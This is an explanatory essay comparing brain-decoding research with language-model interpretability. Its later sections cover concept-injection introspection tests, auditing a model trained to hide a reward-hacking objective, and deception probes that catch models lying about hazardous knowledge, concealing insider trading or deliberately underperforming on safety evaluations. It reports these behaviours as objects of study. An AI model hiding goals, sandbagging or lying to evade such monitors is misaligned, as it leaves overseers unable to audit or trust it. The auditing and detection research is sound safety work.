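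### Gratings that nobody could see

Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, showed how much the input can differ from what a person perceives. Four participants looked at gratings with one of two tilts. Each grating flashed for 17 milliseconds between longer flashes of a masking pattern, and this cycle repeated for 15 seconds. Participants then pressed a button to indicate which tilt they thought had been there. They were right 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

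A linear classifier using 100 voxels from V1 did better, identifying the tilt from a single scan image about 57% of the time and performing above chance for each participant. For gratings that people could see, accuracy was about 80%.

The decoder for masked gratings works, though weakly, when judged against the input. But its output can't be called a readout of what the participants saw, because they could not tell one tilt from the other. Haynes and Rees conclude that V1 can process a tilt without the person becoming aware of it. They leave open whether awareness requires a stronger signal in V1 or a signal that reaches another part of the brain.

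### Checking attention against an instruction

To check a decoder against an inner state, researchers need some other sign of that state. In Kamitani and Tong's experiment with overlaid gratings, the sign was an instruction about which grating to attend to, given by the colour of a central spot. The decoder was right in close to 80% of trials.

Participants had to detect small changes in the width of the attended grating's stripes while ignoring changes in the other grating. They did not report what they had attended to. They were right about the changes 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kamitani and Tong argue that the task was hard enough to keep attention on one grating. In another test, participants attended to different tilts in the left and right halves of the display at the same time, and the decoder could identify both, which again rules out eye movements as the explanation.

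An instruction is still an imperfect label, because attention can wander during a 16-second trial. Let a be the probability that the decoder identifies the grating the person really attended to, and r the probability that the person followed the instruction. If the two kinds of error are independent, the decoder matches the instruction with probability

**ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)**

A match of 80% does not by itself show how accurate the decoder was or how often participants obeyed. The decoder could have been right 80% of the time with participants who always obeyed, or it could have been perfect with participants who obeyed 80% of the time. Both rates could also have been about 89%.

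Horikawa and Kamitani (2022) later extended the result from tilts to pictures in *Attention modulates neural representation to render reconstructions according to subjective appearance*. When people attended to one of two overlaid pictures, the images reconstructed from their brain activity resembled that picture.

### Decoding dreams

Dreams have no stimulus and follow no instruction, so the only available label is the dreamer's later report. In *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep*, Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2013) used such reports to test whether a decoder trained on waking people also works on sleeping people.

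Three participants slept in an fMRI scanner while electrodes recorded their brain waves. When the recording showed a pattern linked to dreaming, usually two or three minutes after they fell asleep, the researchers woke them and asked what they had just been seeing. The participants described it for about half a minute. The researchers repeated this until each person had given at least 200 reports with visual content. The researchers chose the onset of sleep because rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the stage best known for dreams, begins only after about an hour and a half, and waiting that long before each awakening would have been impractical.

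*睡眠中の脳活動パターンからの夢の内容の解読*, a summary in Japanese by Horikawa and Kamitani, describes how the team turned these reports into labels. They extracted the nouns for objects and scenes, then used a dictionary database to group them, so that "boy" and "man" both counted as "male". This gave about 20 categories per person and 60 in all. The participants later looked at web photographs from each category while awake in the scanner. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the brain activity from these sessions and applied them to activity from the nine seconds before each awakening.

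The classifiers first had to choose between two categories, such as "male" and "car", and did so significantly better than chance for 137 of the 405 pairs with enough data. The researchers then combined the classifiers to detect whether each category was present, which worked for 18 of the 60 categories. With a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would give about 20 pairs and three categories, so the decoders recovered some information, but not for most categories.

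Scientific American's *Scientists Read Dreams* gives a more impressive figure. In it, Kamitani says the team could predict whether a man was in the dream with 75–80% accuracy. This figure is for one category, and it is hard to judge without knowing how often men appeared in the reports. If men appeared in a quarter of the reports, a decoder that always answered "no" would be right 75% of the time.

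### When the report is itself in doubt

Dream reports are poor labels by the usual standards. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* points out that they tend to be distorted or fragmentary, because people form new memories badly while asleep. Suppose cars appear in 60 of 200 dreams but the dreamer mentions them in only 40 of those 60. A perfect car detector scored against the reports would appear to produce 20 false positives.

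Something like this may have happened in the dream study. The decoder also gave high scores to categories that a participant had not mentioned but that were closely related to ones they had. Horikawa and Kamitani suggest that the decoder may have picked up things that were in the dream but missing from the report. A more mundane explanation is that related categories produce similar brain activity. Photographs of streets often contain cars, so a decoder trained on them may give "car" a high score whenever someone pictures a street. Researchers could measure this overlap in waking participants by showing them empty streets. But even if the overlap were small, nobody could check whether a particular dream had a car in it.

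The results give some reason to trust the reports. Scores for the reported categories were highest in roughly the last 15 seconds before waking. If participants had made up a story once awake, earlier brain activity should not have predicted it. The location of the activity also fit the reports. An area that responds to faces was better for detecting people, and one that responds to scenes was better for detecting streets and buildings. So the decoder and the reports probably both carry some information about the dream, and each is evidence for the other. But their agreement on average does not show which is right when they disagree about a single dream.

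Some researchers have hoped to do without dreamers' reports. *Reporting dream experience* quotes the psychologists Hall and Van de Castle, who imagined in 1966 that instruments might one day allow dreams to be "televized". It also describes a thought experiment by Antti Revonsuo, in which researchers build one model of a dream from brain activity and another from the dreamer's report, then compare them. A match would support both models, but if they differed, the researchers would need some further reason to prefer one.

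Asking people during the dream, as the dialogue study set out to do, removes much of the problem of memory, but it still relies on the dreamer's answers.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Network researchers can set part of a network's inner state themselves and check whether its report is correct, rather than relying on the report to find out what the state was. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude, the family of language models made by his employer, Anthropic.

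The experiment has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtract the average activations for other words. The difference is the concept vector.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into it and may do so on this trial.
3. Add the concept vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model reads the question and answers.
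4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A second language model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the word. The order matters because steering makes a model more likely to write the word, and the model could then infer the injection from its own answer. When the injected word was "ocean", one failed answer denied any injected thought, then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

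Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, gave these results:

| What the researcher did | Result |
|---|---|
| Injected a concept at the best layer and strength | Detected and named in about 20% of trials |
| Injected nothing | 0 false alarms in 100 trials |
| Injected a concept, but invited the model to discuss any topic it liked if it detected nothing | Detected in 18% of 50 trials |
| Injected a random vector of much greater length | Detected in 9 of 100 trials |
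| Injected a concept and asked only whether anything was unusual | 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of it |

A "yes" from this model is therefore informative. With 0 false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, but even then correct detections would be far more common than false alarms. A "no" is only weak evidence that no concept was injected. If half of all trials had an injection and every failure to detect one were a denial, a concept would have been present in 44% of the trials in which the model denied it.

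Injecting a concept did not increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no", which is evidence against a general bias toward "yes". The model might also claim to detect a thought just to bring up a word related to the concept, but the detection rate hardly changed when it was invited to discuss any topic and could use the word without making that claim.

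The released versions of Claude had almost no false alarms, but versions trained to avoid refusing requests sometimes had many. Models trained only to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, also often had high false-alarm rates, and none of them detected injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. Reporting only the successful detections would have hidden this difference.

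In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's own reply, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When he added the vector for "bread" to its activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. So its answer depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text.

Another of his experiments resembles the attention study. He told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations aligned with the vector for that word. The alignment was stronger when he told them to think about aquariums than when he told them not to, but it was above the baseline in both cases. As with the overlaid gratings, the label is the instruction, and the activations show that it had an effect.

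The main experiment has known answers only in a limited sense. The researcher knows which vector he added, but its label comes from the prompt that produced it, which is again an input. Nobody knows the right answer for random vectors, and the words the model gave for them showed no pattern. Lindsey suspects the model made them up. He also warns that the model may invent descriptions of how an injected thought feels, even when it names the right concept.

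The wording of the question and the grading rules can change the score. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar question and rejects answers such as "Yes, I detect a" followed by the right word, because this phrasing suggests that the model is claiming to detect an object instead of a thought.

In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) independently repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model with public weights, and also found a success rate of 20%. But performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example by asking the model to pick the injected concept from a list. The model was better at judging the strength of an injection, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time. It may register a disturbance more reliably than it identifies the content. That would fit the occasional detection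 of random vectors, and it makes the 20% figure a weak basis for trusting what models say about their ordinary processing.

### A chip whose workings are known

Injecting a concept gives researchers a known state, but they still don't know how the model arrives at its answer. To test whether a method can recover a mechanism, they need a system whose mechanism they already know.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out the connections of its 3,510 transistors, which made an exact simulation possible. The paper treats three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Engineers understand the chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers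 held in small stores called registers. A good method should lead towards that description.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a lesion experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that a game happened to need while it was starting up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor needed only by Donkey Kong is specialized for that game.

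The other analyses were misleading in different ways:

- **Tuning:** Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, as a neuron might respond to a particular tilt. The researchers knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting brightness.
- **Regional averages:** Activity averaged over parts of the chip, much as a voxel averages over neurons, showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. These were by-products of the computation.
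- **Influence between regions:** Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where results are stored, but in Pitfall it missed the effect in the other direction.
- **Summary patterns:** A method that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns found some that followed the chip's clock and one that followed whether the chip was reading or writing memory.

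The last result was correct, and it resembles a successful decoding study. The activity carries information about reading and writing, and the chip uses that signal. But Jonas and Kording did not learn from it how the chip executes an instruction, and decoding a variable that a system uses can likewise leave the system's mechanism unknown.

The relevance of this result to neuroscience depends on how closely a chip resembles a brain. A chip has one kind of transistor, little redundancy and no randomness, while losing a single neuron rarely disables a mammal. Jonas and Kording accept these differences, but argue that most of them should make the chip easier to understand than a brain. A stronger objection is that they used games as the chip's behaviours. A game uses many functions at once, and they concede that the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic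 operation. Neuroscientists do try to isolate functions in this way, for instance by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to made-up words, though they seldom isolate them so cleanly. The study is strong evidence that complete data and standard analyses are not enough to understand a system, but weaker evidence that careful experiments would also fail.

### Testing neuroscience tools on networks

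Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools, but proposes testing them on artificial neural networks instead of a microprocessor. Artificial networks are more like brains. Their units take weighted sums of their inputs, they learn from examples, and those trained to recognise objects predict activity in visual cortex fairly well.

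Lindsay considers it an advantage to test analysis methods on a trained network because nobody knows in advance how the network works. Researchers who know the right answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing, then credit the method. Researchers also tend to build test systems with simple, tidy mechanisms, which favours methods that look for such mechanisms.

A researcher who has no list of correct answers can instead test an interpretability tool's predictions. She uses the tool to form a hypothesis about how the network works, then runs a new experiment that would come out differently if the hypothesis were wrong. Suppose the tool suggests that a group of units tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Activation patching on those units should then change the verb's form and leave unrelated words alone. A tool is useful if its hypotheses regularly survive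 such experiments.

Some neuroscience tools have already done badly in artificial networks. Neuroscientists have long studied cells that respond strongly to one kind of stimulus. Lindsay cites several studies in which such selectivity had little to do with how well a network performed, and sometimes went with worse performance. Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between activity patterns, and another study found that these distances depend partly on features of a network unrelated to its function.

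### Networks with planted mechanisms

Interpretability researchers have also built networks whose workings they know in advance. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Because the weights come from the program rather than from training, the researchers know what every component does.

For example, a program might calculate, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The compiled network first marks each letter with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position. For the letters a, x, b, x, the marks are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

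Knowing the program a network implements makes it possible to detect wrong inferences from a probe. Each letter's identity is present in the activations, so a probe could learn to separate vowels from consonants. Its success wouldn't show that the network uses this distinction, because the program doesn't include it. In a naturally trained model, the same mistaken inference might go unchallenged.

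Compiled networks are unusually tidy, however. Tracr gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, so the variables don't overlap as they would in superposition. In the Tracr paper, compressing some of the networks forced variables to share space.

InterpBench, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), goes further by training the networks. The researchers start with an algorithm and assign each of its steps to a component of a transformer. During training, they take two inputs and swap the value of one step between them, both in the algorithm and in the network. They adjust the network's weights until the two give the same output. They also swap the values of components that have no assigned step, and penalise the network if its output changes. The resulting network has a known circuit and weights learned by gradient descent, so others can use it to test methods meant to find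 circuits.

Larger models need a looser approach. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a goal and conceal it. Developers commonly train assistants with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers taught the assistant about supposed errors in this scoring, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited errors it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from the reward model.

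Four teams who did not know the model's goal tried to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and they succeeded using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Since the successful teams had several kinds of access, their success does not show that reading activations alone would have been enough.

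This ground truth also differs from Tracr's. Marks and colleagues knew what they had trained the model to do, but not which components did it. They could therefore check an auditor's conclusion about the model's goal, but testing a claim that a particular feature implements that goal still requires an intervention.

### Are planted mechanisms too easy to find?

A method may work on a model deliberately given a goal but fail on one that acquired a similar goal during ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave a concrete reason for this concern in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compared the activations of models trained further on a narrow topic with those of the original models. The difference was visible even on the first few words of unrelated text. Adding this difference to the model's activations made the model produce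 text resembling the extra training material.

An auditor could exploit such a trace using a method that would not work elsewhere. A model that acquired a goal gradually, while training on billions of unrelated documents, may have no such trace and no earlier version without the goal to compare it with.

Researchers can respond by making the planted behaviour harder to find. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the extra training largely removed the trace. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, planted in different ways. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples, and further training against disclosing the behaviour made auditing harder. The benchmark's automated investigator did best with tools that queried the model without looking inside it, although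 tools that read activations sometimes helped. A result from a single planted model may therefore depend heavily on how its makers planted the behaviour.

Blind tests also address part of Lindsay's objection to known answers. The teams auditing Marks and colleagues' model didn't know its goal, so they could not steer their analysis towards it. But they knew there was something to find, which a real auditor might not. Including some models with no planted behaviour would let researchers count false alarms, as Lindsey did with trials in which he injected nothing.

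Built models are most useful for ruling methods out. If a method cannot recover an algorithm that someone compiled into a small transformer, there is little reason to believe its account of a large one. Success on a built model is weaker evidence, because it transfers to a natural model only if both are hard to interpret in the same ways, and nobody can check that directly without already knowing the natural model's mechanism. For natural models, researchers have to use Lindsay's test and check whether the method predicts the results of untried interventions.

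## Detecting lies in people and in language models

Researchers have tried to detect lies from brain scans and from the activations of language models. A lie usually comes with something else, such as extra effort or a particular choice of words, and a decoder can score well by detecting that instead of the lie itself.

### Instructed lies in the scanner

In the standard fMRI design, researchers tell volunteers when to lie. In one of the earliest studies, researchers gave each volunteer two playing cards and told the volunteer to admit having one and deny having the other. They then showed the volunteer a series of cards in the scanner and compared brain activity during lies and true answers. Kozel and colleagues used a mock theft instead. Volunteers took either a ring or a watch, put it in a locker and denied having taken either object, so one denial was a lie and the other was true.

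Pooled results from 23 studies show more activity during lies in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the insula, though no area showed this increase in nearly all the studies. These are group averages, but a lie detector has to work on one person. Reported accuracies for individuals range from 69% to 100%. For single answers, Langleben and colleagues reported 78%, and Davatzikos and colleagues reported 88% on the same data. But in that experiment true answers required a much rarer button press than lies did, so the decoder may have detected the rarer movement.

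Few studies checked how often brain scans misclassified truthful people as liars. Kozel and colleagues did so with 25 volunteers, chosen from 36 because the method had already worked on them in a mock theft. Some of the 25 then committed a second mock crime, and all 25 denied it. The method identified every liar but also classified 67% of the truthful volunteers as liars.

### Memory, effort and selfishness

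A person who takes a ring and leaves a watch in the drawer will remember the ring better, and that alone could produce a difference in a brain scan. Hakun and colleagues asked people to pick a number in secret and later deny having picked it. In another condition, the same people only watched numbers appear. All three people they analysed had stronger prefrontal and parietal activity for the chosen number in both conditions, so the difference did not require lying.

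Gamer and colleagues asked people to memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press a button whenever any picture appeared. Nobody lied, yet the memorised items produced extra activity in prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying. Concluding from such activity that someone is lying is therefore a weak reverse inference.

Effort may also explain the extra brain activity during lies. A liar usually has to keep the true answer in mind while holding it back, and the areas that are more active during lies also help to control attention and memory. But a well-rehearsed lie may take less effort than a painful truth. One early study found that memorised lies produced less activity than fresh ones in almost every area linked to deception.

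Volunteers who lie on instruction also have little at stake, and their beliefs about the test may matter. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013) found that brain activity during lies about a mock theft differed depending on whether people believed a lie detector was switched on.

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, let people decide whether to lie. In the scanner, 33 participants sent messages to another player about two ways of splitting money. One option paid the participant more, and the second paid the other player more. Only the participant saw the amounts, but the other player made the choice. The messages took the form "Option A will earn you more money than B", so recommending the selfish option meant lying. In a control task with the same payments, the messages were instead "I prefer that you choose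 option A", which let participants be selfish without lying.

The researchers trained a decoder on all but one of the participants, then gave it two images from the remaining person, one averaged over lies and one over true messages. It identified which was which for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%). It did much worse on single messages, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.566. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen true message. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to rank true messages above lies.

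Lee and colleagues then applied the same decoder to the control task, in which nobody lied. It separated selfish from generous choices in 69.7% of people, which was not significantly worse than it did on lies. It could not tell lies from selfish choices that involved no lie.

To correct this, they removed from the decoder's weights whatever pointed in the direction of selfishness:

**b′ = b − ((c·b) / (c·c)) c**

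Here b holds the original weights, and c holds each voxel's covariance with selfish choices in the control task. Interpretability researchers use the same projection to remove a concept from a network's activations, but here it is applied to the decoder. The corrected decoder distinguished lies from merely selfish choices with an AUROC of 0.533. There seems to be some signal specific to lying, but a decoder that ranks a lie above a selfish choice 53 times out of 100 is useless for judging an individual answer.

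### *United States v. Semrau*

Two American companies began selling fMRI lie detection in 2006. One of them, Cephos, scanned Lorne Semrau, who was on trial for healthcare fraud and said he had not broken the law intentionally. He offered the results as evidence that he was telling the truth, but the trial court refused to admit them. The jury convicted him on three counts.

Semrau appealed to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Judge Stranch, who wrote the opinion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), noted that no court in any jurisdiction had decided the question before. The judges unanimously upheld the exclusion of the evidence on two grounds, according to Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012). It did not meet Rule 702, the standard for scientific testimony, and it failed under Rule 403, which weighs the value of evidence against its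 potential to prejudice a jury.

The magistrate judge who first examined the evidence pointed out that nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. Cephos had scanned Semrau three times and discounted the one session that indicated deception, saying he had been tired. Inconsistent sessions are unsurprising, given that *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* cites an average test-retest reliability of 0.397 for fMRI experiments with a task, where 1 would mean that people's results keep the same relative positions from one session to the next.

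The court did not rule out fMRI lie detection for good. *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a post on the law blog Day on Torts, quotes the judges as accepting that a future technology may be reliable enough.

### From true sentences to deceptive instructions

Early probes for lies in language models actually distinguished true sentences from false ones. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's internal states to predict whether a statement was true.

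Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needed no labels. They paired two versions of each statement, one presenting it as true and the other as false. The probe assigns probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two versions, and training adjusts it to make this quantity small:

**(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²**

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is right. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. The formula's weakness is that other properties besides truth can also belong to exactly one version. If a character in the text gives an opinion on the statement, exactly one version agrees with the character, so a probe for the character's opinion would satisfy the formula just as well.

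Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes of the kind Azaria and Mitchell had trained failed on negated sentences, even when these were negations of statements from the training data. To see how this can happen, suppose a network has one unit that is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and another that takes the same values depending on whether the sentence would be true without the word "not". The units always agree on sentences without "not", so a probe trained only on those could use either. If it uses the second, it will label "The sky is not blue" as true.

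Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the intention to deceive instead. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Goldowsky-Dill's team instructs a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world. They put the same words into its reply either way, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", so the words can't reveal which instruction the model received. They then train a linear probe to identify the instruction from the activations. The probe does not get the last five tokens, so it uses the model's state from before the sentence has become true or false.

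A probe trained on these simple facts detected more realistic deception with an AUROC above 0.96, including cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. This was a much harder test than classifying new sentences like those it was trained on, and the result made probes look promising as lie detectors.

### Truth, belief, wording and intent

Suppose a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that responds to this answer could be tracking the falsehood of the sentence, its conflict with what the model believes, the words themselves or an intention to mislead. In an ordinary lie, all of these occur together. Other cases separate them:

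| Case | Is the sentence false? | Does it conflict with the model's belief? | Is it meant to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Line for a confused character in a novel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie that happens to be true | No | Yes | Yes |
| True but misleading answer | No | No | Yes |

Brain activity can reflect what a person believes rather than what is true. *fMRI and Lie Detection* (MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, 2016) describes an experiment by Rissman and colleagues in which people judged whether they had seen faces before. Their brain activity was similar whether they correctly recognised a face or wrongly believed they had seen it. Even a perfect lie detector based on such activity would clear a witness who was sincerely mistaken.

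A language model can play a character with its own beliefs, so it is harder than with a person to say whose belief counts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters, such as conspiracy theorists, who reject established facts. They tested whether eight earlier probes still flagged the false answers. Many failed, particularly when the researchers compared correct and incorrect answers from the same character. Probes that seem to detect falsehood may therefore depend partly on differences between prompts.

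*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled test of whether lie detectors respond to a model's beliefs or to its wording. It uses Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, which defines a lie as a statement that conflicts with what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. In one part of the collection, a model says that it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. Nearly all of these lies deny knowledge and most of the honest answers don't, so checking only whether the reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916 for Llama 3.3 70B.

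To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." There were 78 lies and 112 honest replies. They tested two directions:

- **Persona:** the difference in mean activation between playing deceptive and honest characters.
- **Knowledge:** the difference in mean activation between questions the model can answer and questions nobody can, such as private details of real places, with the same written denial after every question.

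The persona direction scored 0.721, but 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733 on the same replies. The knowledge direction scored 0.793, higher than nearly all the random directions. It also worked on identical denials in Mistral, and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

A lie of this kind consists of a denial and the knowledge that makes it false. The denial is visible in the text, so only the knowledge has to be detected in the activations. The comparison is still imperfect because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction could be detecting a difference between the questions.

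Al Zami and colleagues also removed the direction associated with the wording of a denial, much as Lee and colleagues removed selfishness. The knowledge direction's score then fell from 0.865 to 0.349 on the full set of hazardous questions, but barely changed on the identical replies, from 0.793 to 0.792. So most of its success on the full set depended on wording, as most of the brain decoder's success depended on selfishness.

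There is less evidence that any probe detects intent. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that such probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. But an instruction to pretend to be deceptive also tells the model to play a role, and the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

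The probe also flagged an honest answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who had a reason to lie. The answer was true and not misleading, so the probe may have been responding to a situation in which people often lie, rather than to lying itself. Similarly, an fMRI lie detector may respond to a volunteer's memory of a stolen ring rather than to a lie about it.

Steering gives some evidence that the persona direction affects behaviour. In 27 scenarios, Al Zami and colleagues asked Llama about facts it had a reason to hide. Adding the direction lowered its average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two random directions had no such effect. The answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may change the role the model plays rather than its intention.

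### New kinds of lie

A probe for catching lies in practice has to work on lies unlike those in its training data. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained linear probes on separate examples of honest and deceptive text and tested them on four kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 24B. The table gives the AUROC for probes at two depths, a fifth and about two thirds of the way through the network. The last column is for a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, using activations from the deeper layer after a follow-up question asked whether the answer was deceptive.

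| Kind of lie | Early layer | Deeper layer | Trained on this kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about itself to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The last column shows that the activations differ between lies and honest answers in every case, but the direction of the difference varies. A score of 0.13 is far from random, and it means that something the probe associated with lying was more common in honest answers to these questions. But the high scores in the last column don't prove that each kind of lie has a separate signal, since a probe trained on denials of knowledge can do well by detecting denials.

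A more complicated probe does not solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues tried one that allows for interactions between activations and another designed to separate truth from negation. On average, neither did much better than the ordinary linear probe.

Natarajan and colleagues found similar variation on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The standard instruction-pair probe scored 0.984 when the model had to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374 when the model was under pressure to lie about a set of known facts. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same facts. The researchers recommend that developers decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train a probe for each. This should help with the lies developers anticipate, but they can't train probes for kinds of deception they haven't thought of.

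*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The researchers padded the honest prompts to match the length of the prompts for lies, so length does not explain the result. But the result does not show that the probe would work when the reason for lying changes, and the probe could have detected a request to lie rather than the lie itself.

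*Did you lie?* (2026) tested detectors on 31 models that lied because of a prompt and on 13 models trained to hide a belief. On prompted lies, the detectors worked better in more capable models. Every detector based on activations did much worse on the trained models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). The comparison somewhat favoured the judge, because the researchers had used the written reasoning to verify that the models held the beliefs. Other comparisons of probes with monitors that read only text have had mixed results, according to *Telling FIBS* (2026).

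The labels add to the uncertainty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need, because they can seldom be confident that a model was strategically deceptive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a fairly clear rule for instructed lies. A response counts if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. As in the card experiments, these lies are told on request, which makes them a weak model of lies that nobody requested. For less artificial cases, researchers often rely on judgement. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), for example, another language model labelled each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive.

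### When lies are rare

A detector with a good AUROC can still miss lies when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. Al Zami and colleagues trained an instruction-pair probe that ranked lies about hazardous knowledge well, with an AUROC of 0.936. When they set its threshold to flag 1% of Llama's answers to ordinary instructions, it caught none of the 139 lies. The lies scored higher than honest answers to the same kind of question, but all these scores were below the threshold.

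The instruction-pair probe caught an average of 32% of Llama's lies across the datasets when a separate threshold was set for each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers. The persona direction caught the most, at 47%.

Suppose a company uses the persona direction to check 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. It would flag 47 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only 4.5% of the flagged answers would be lies. The fMRI method that identified every liar also flagged 67% of truthful people. If 100 of 100,000 people were lying, it would flag all 100 along with about 66,900 truthful people, so only 0.15% of the people flagged would be liars.

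False alarms matter most when the concept is rare, and this applies to the persona direction as it does to the sparse-autoencoder feature labelled "deception". The persona direction's false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05% for half of its alarms to be correct.

The real false alarm rate may be much higher than 1%, because it varies with the kind of honest answer. Al Zami and colleagues built another direction from characters who deny knowing things. At the threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, this direction flagged 95% of honest denials of knowledge, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. The overall false alarm rate was about 6%, because denials made up 135 of the 2,000 honest answers in that dataset. If half the honest answers had been denials, it would have been nearly 48%.

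About 4.5% of the flagged answers are lies, and whether that is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A reviewer who reads all 1,046 flagged answers will see 47 of the 100 lies while reading about 1% of the total, which may be a good use of her time. But a flag alone would not justify deciding that a particular answer was a lie.

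## Turning activity into images and sentences

A lie detector gives one number per answer. Other systems turn measured activity into a picture or sentence, usually with the help of an image or language model. Their output is easier to read than a score but harder to judge, because these models can produce a convincing picture or sentence from very little evidence.

### From choosing pictures to drawing them

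In 2008, Kay and colleagues showed that decoding could work for pictures absent from the training data. They fitted an encoding model that predicted each voxel's response from features of an image. Given a new scan, they predicted the activity for every candidate picture and chose the picture whose prediction matched best. The result was therefore always one of the candidates, even if the choice was wrong. This method identified new pictures from a set of 1,000, according to *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024), a critical study of later systems.

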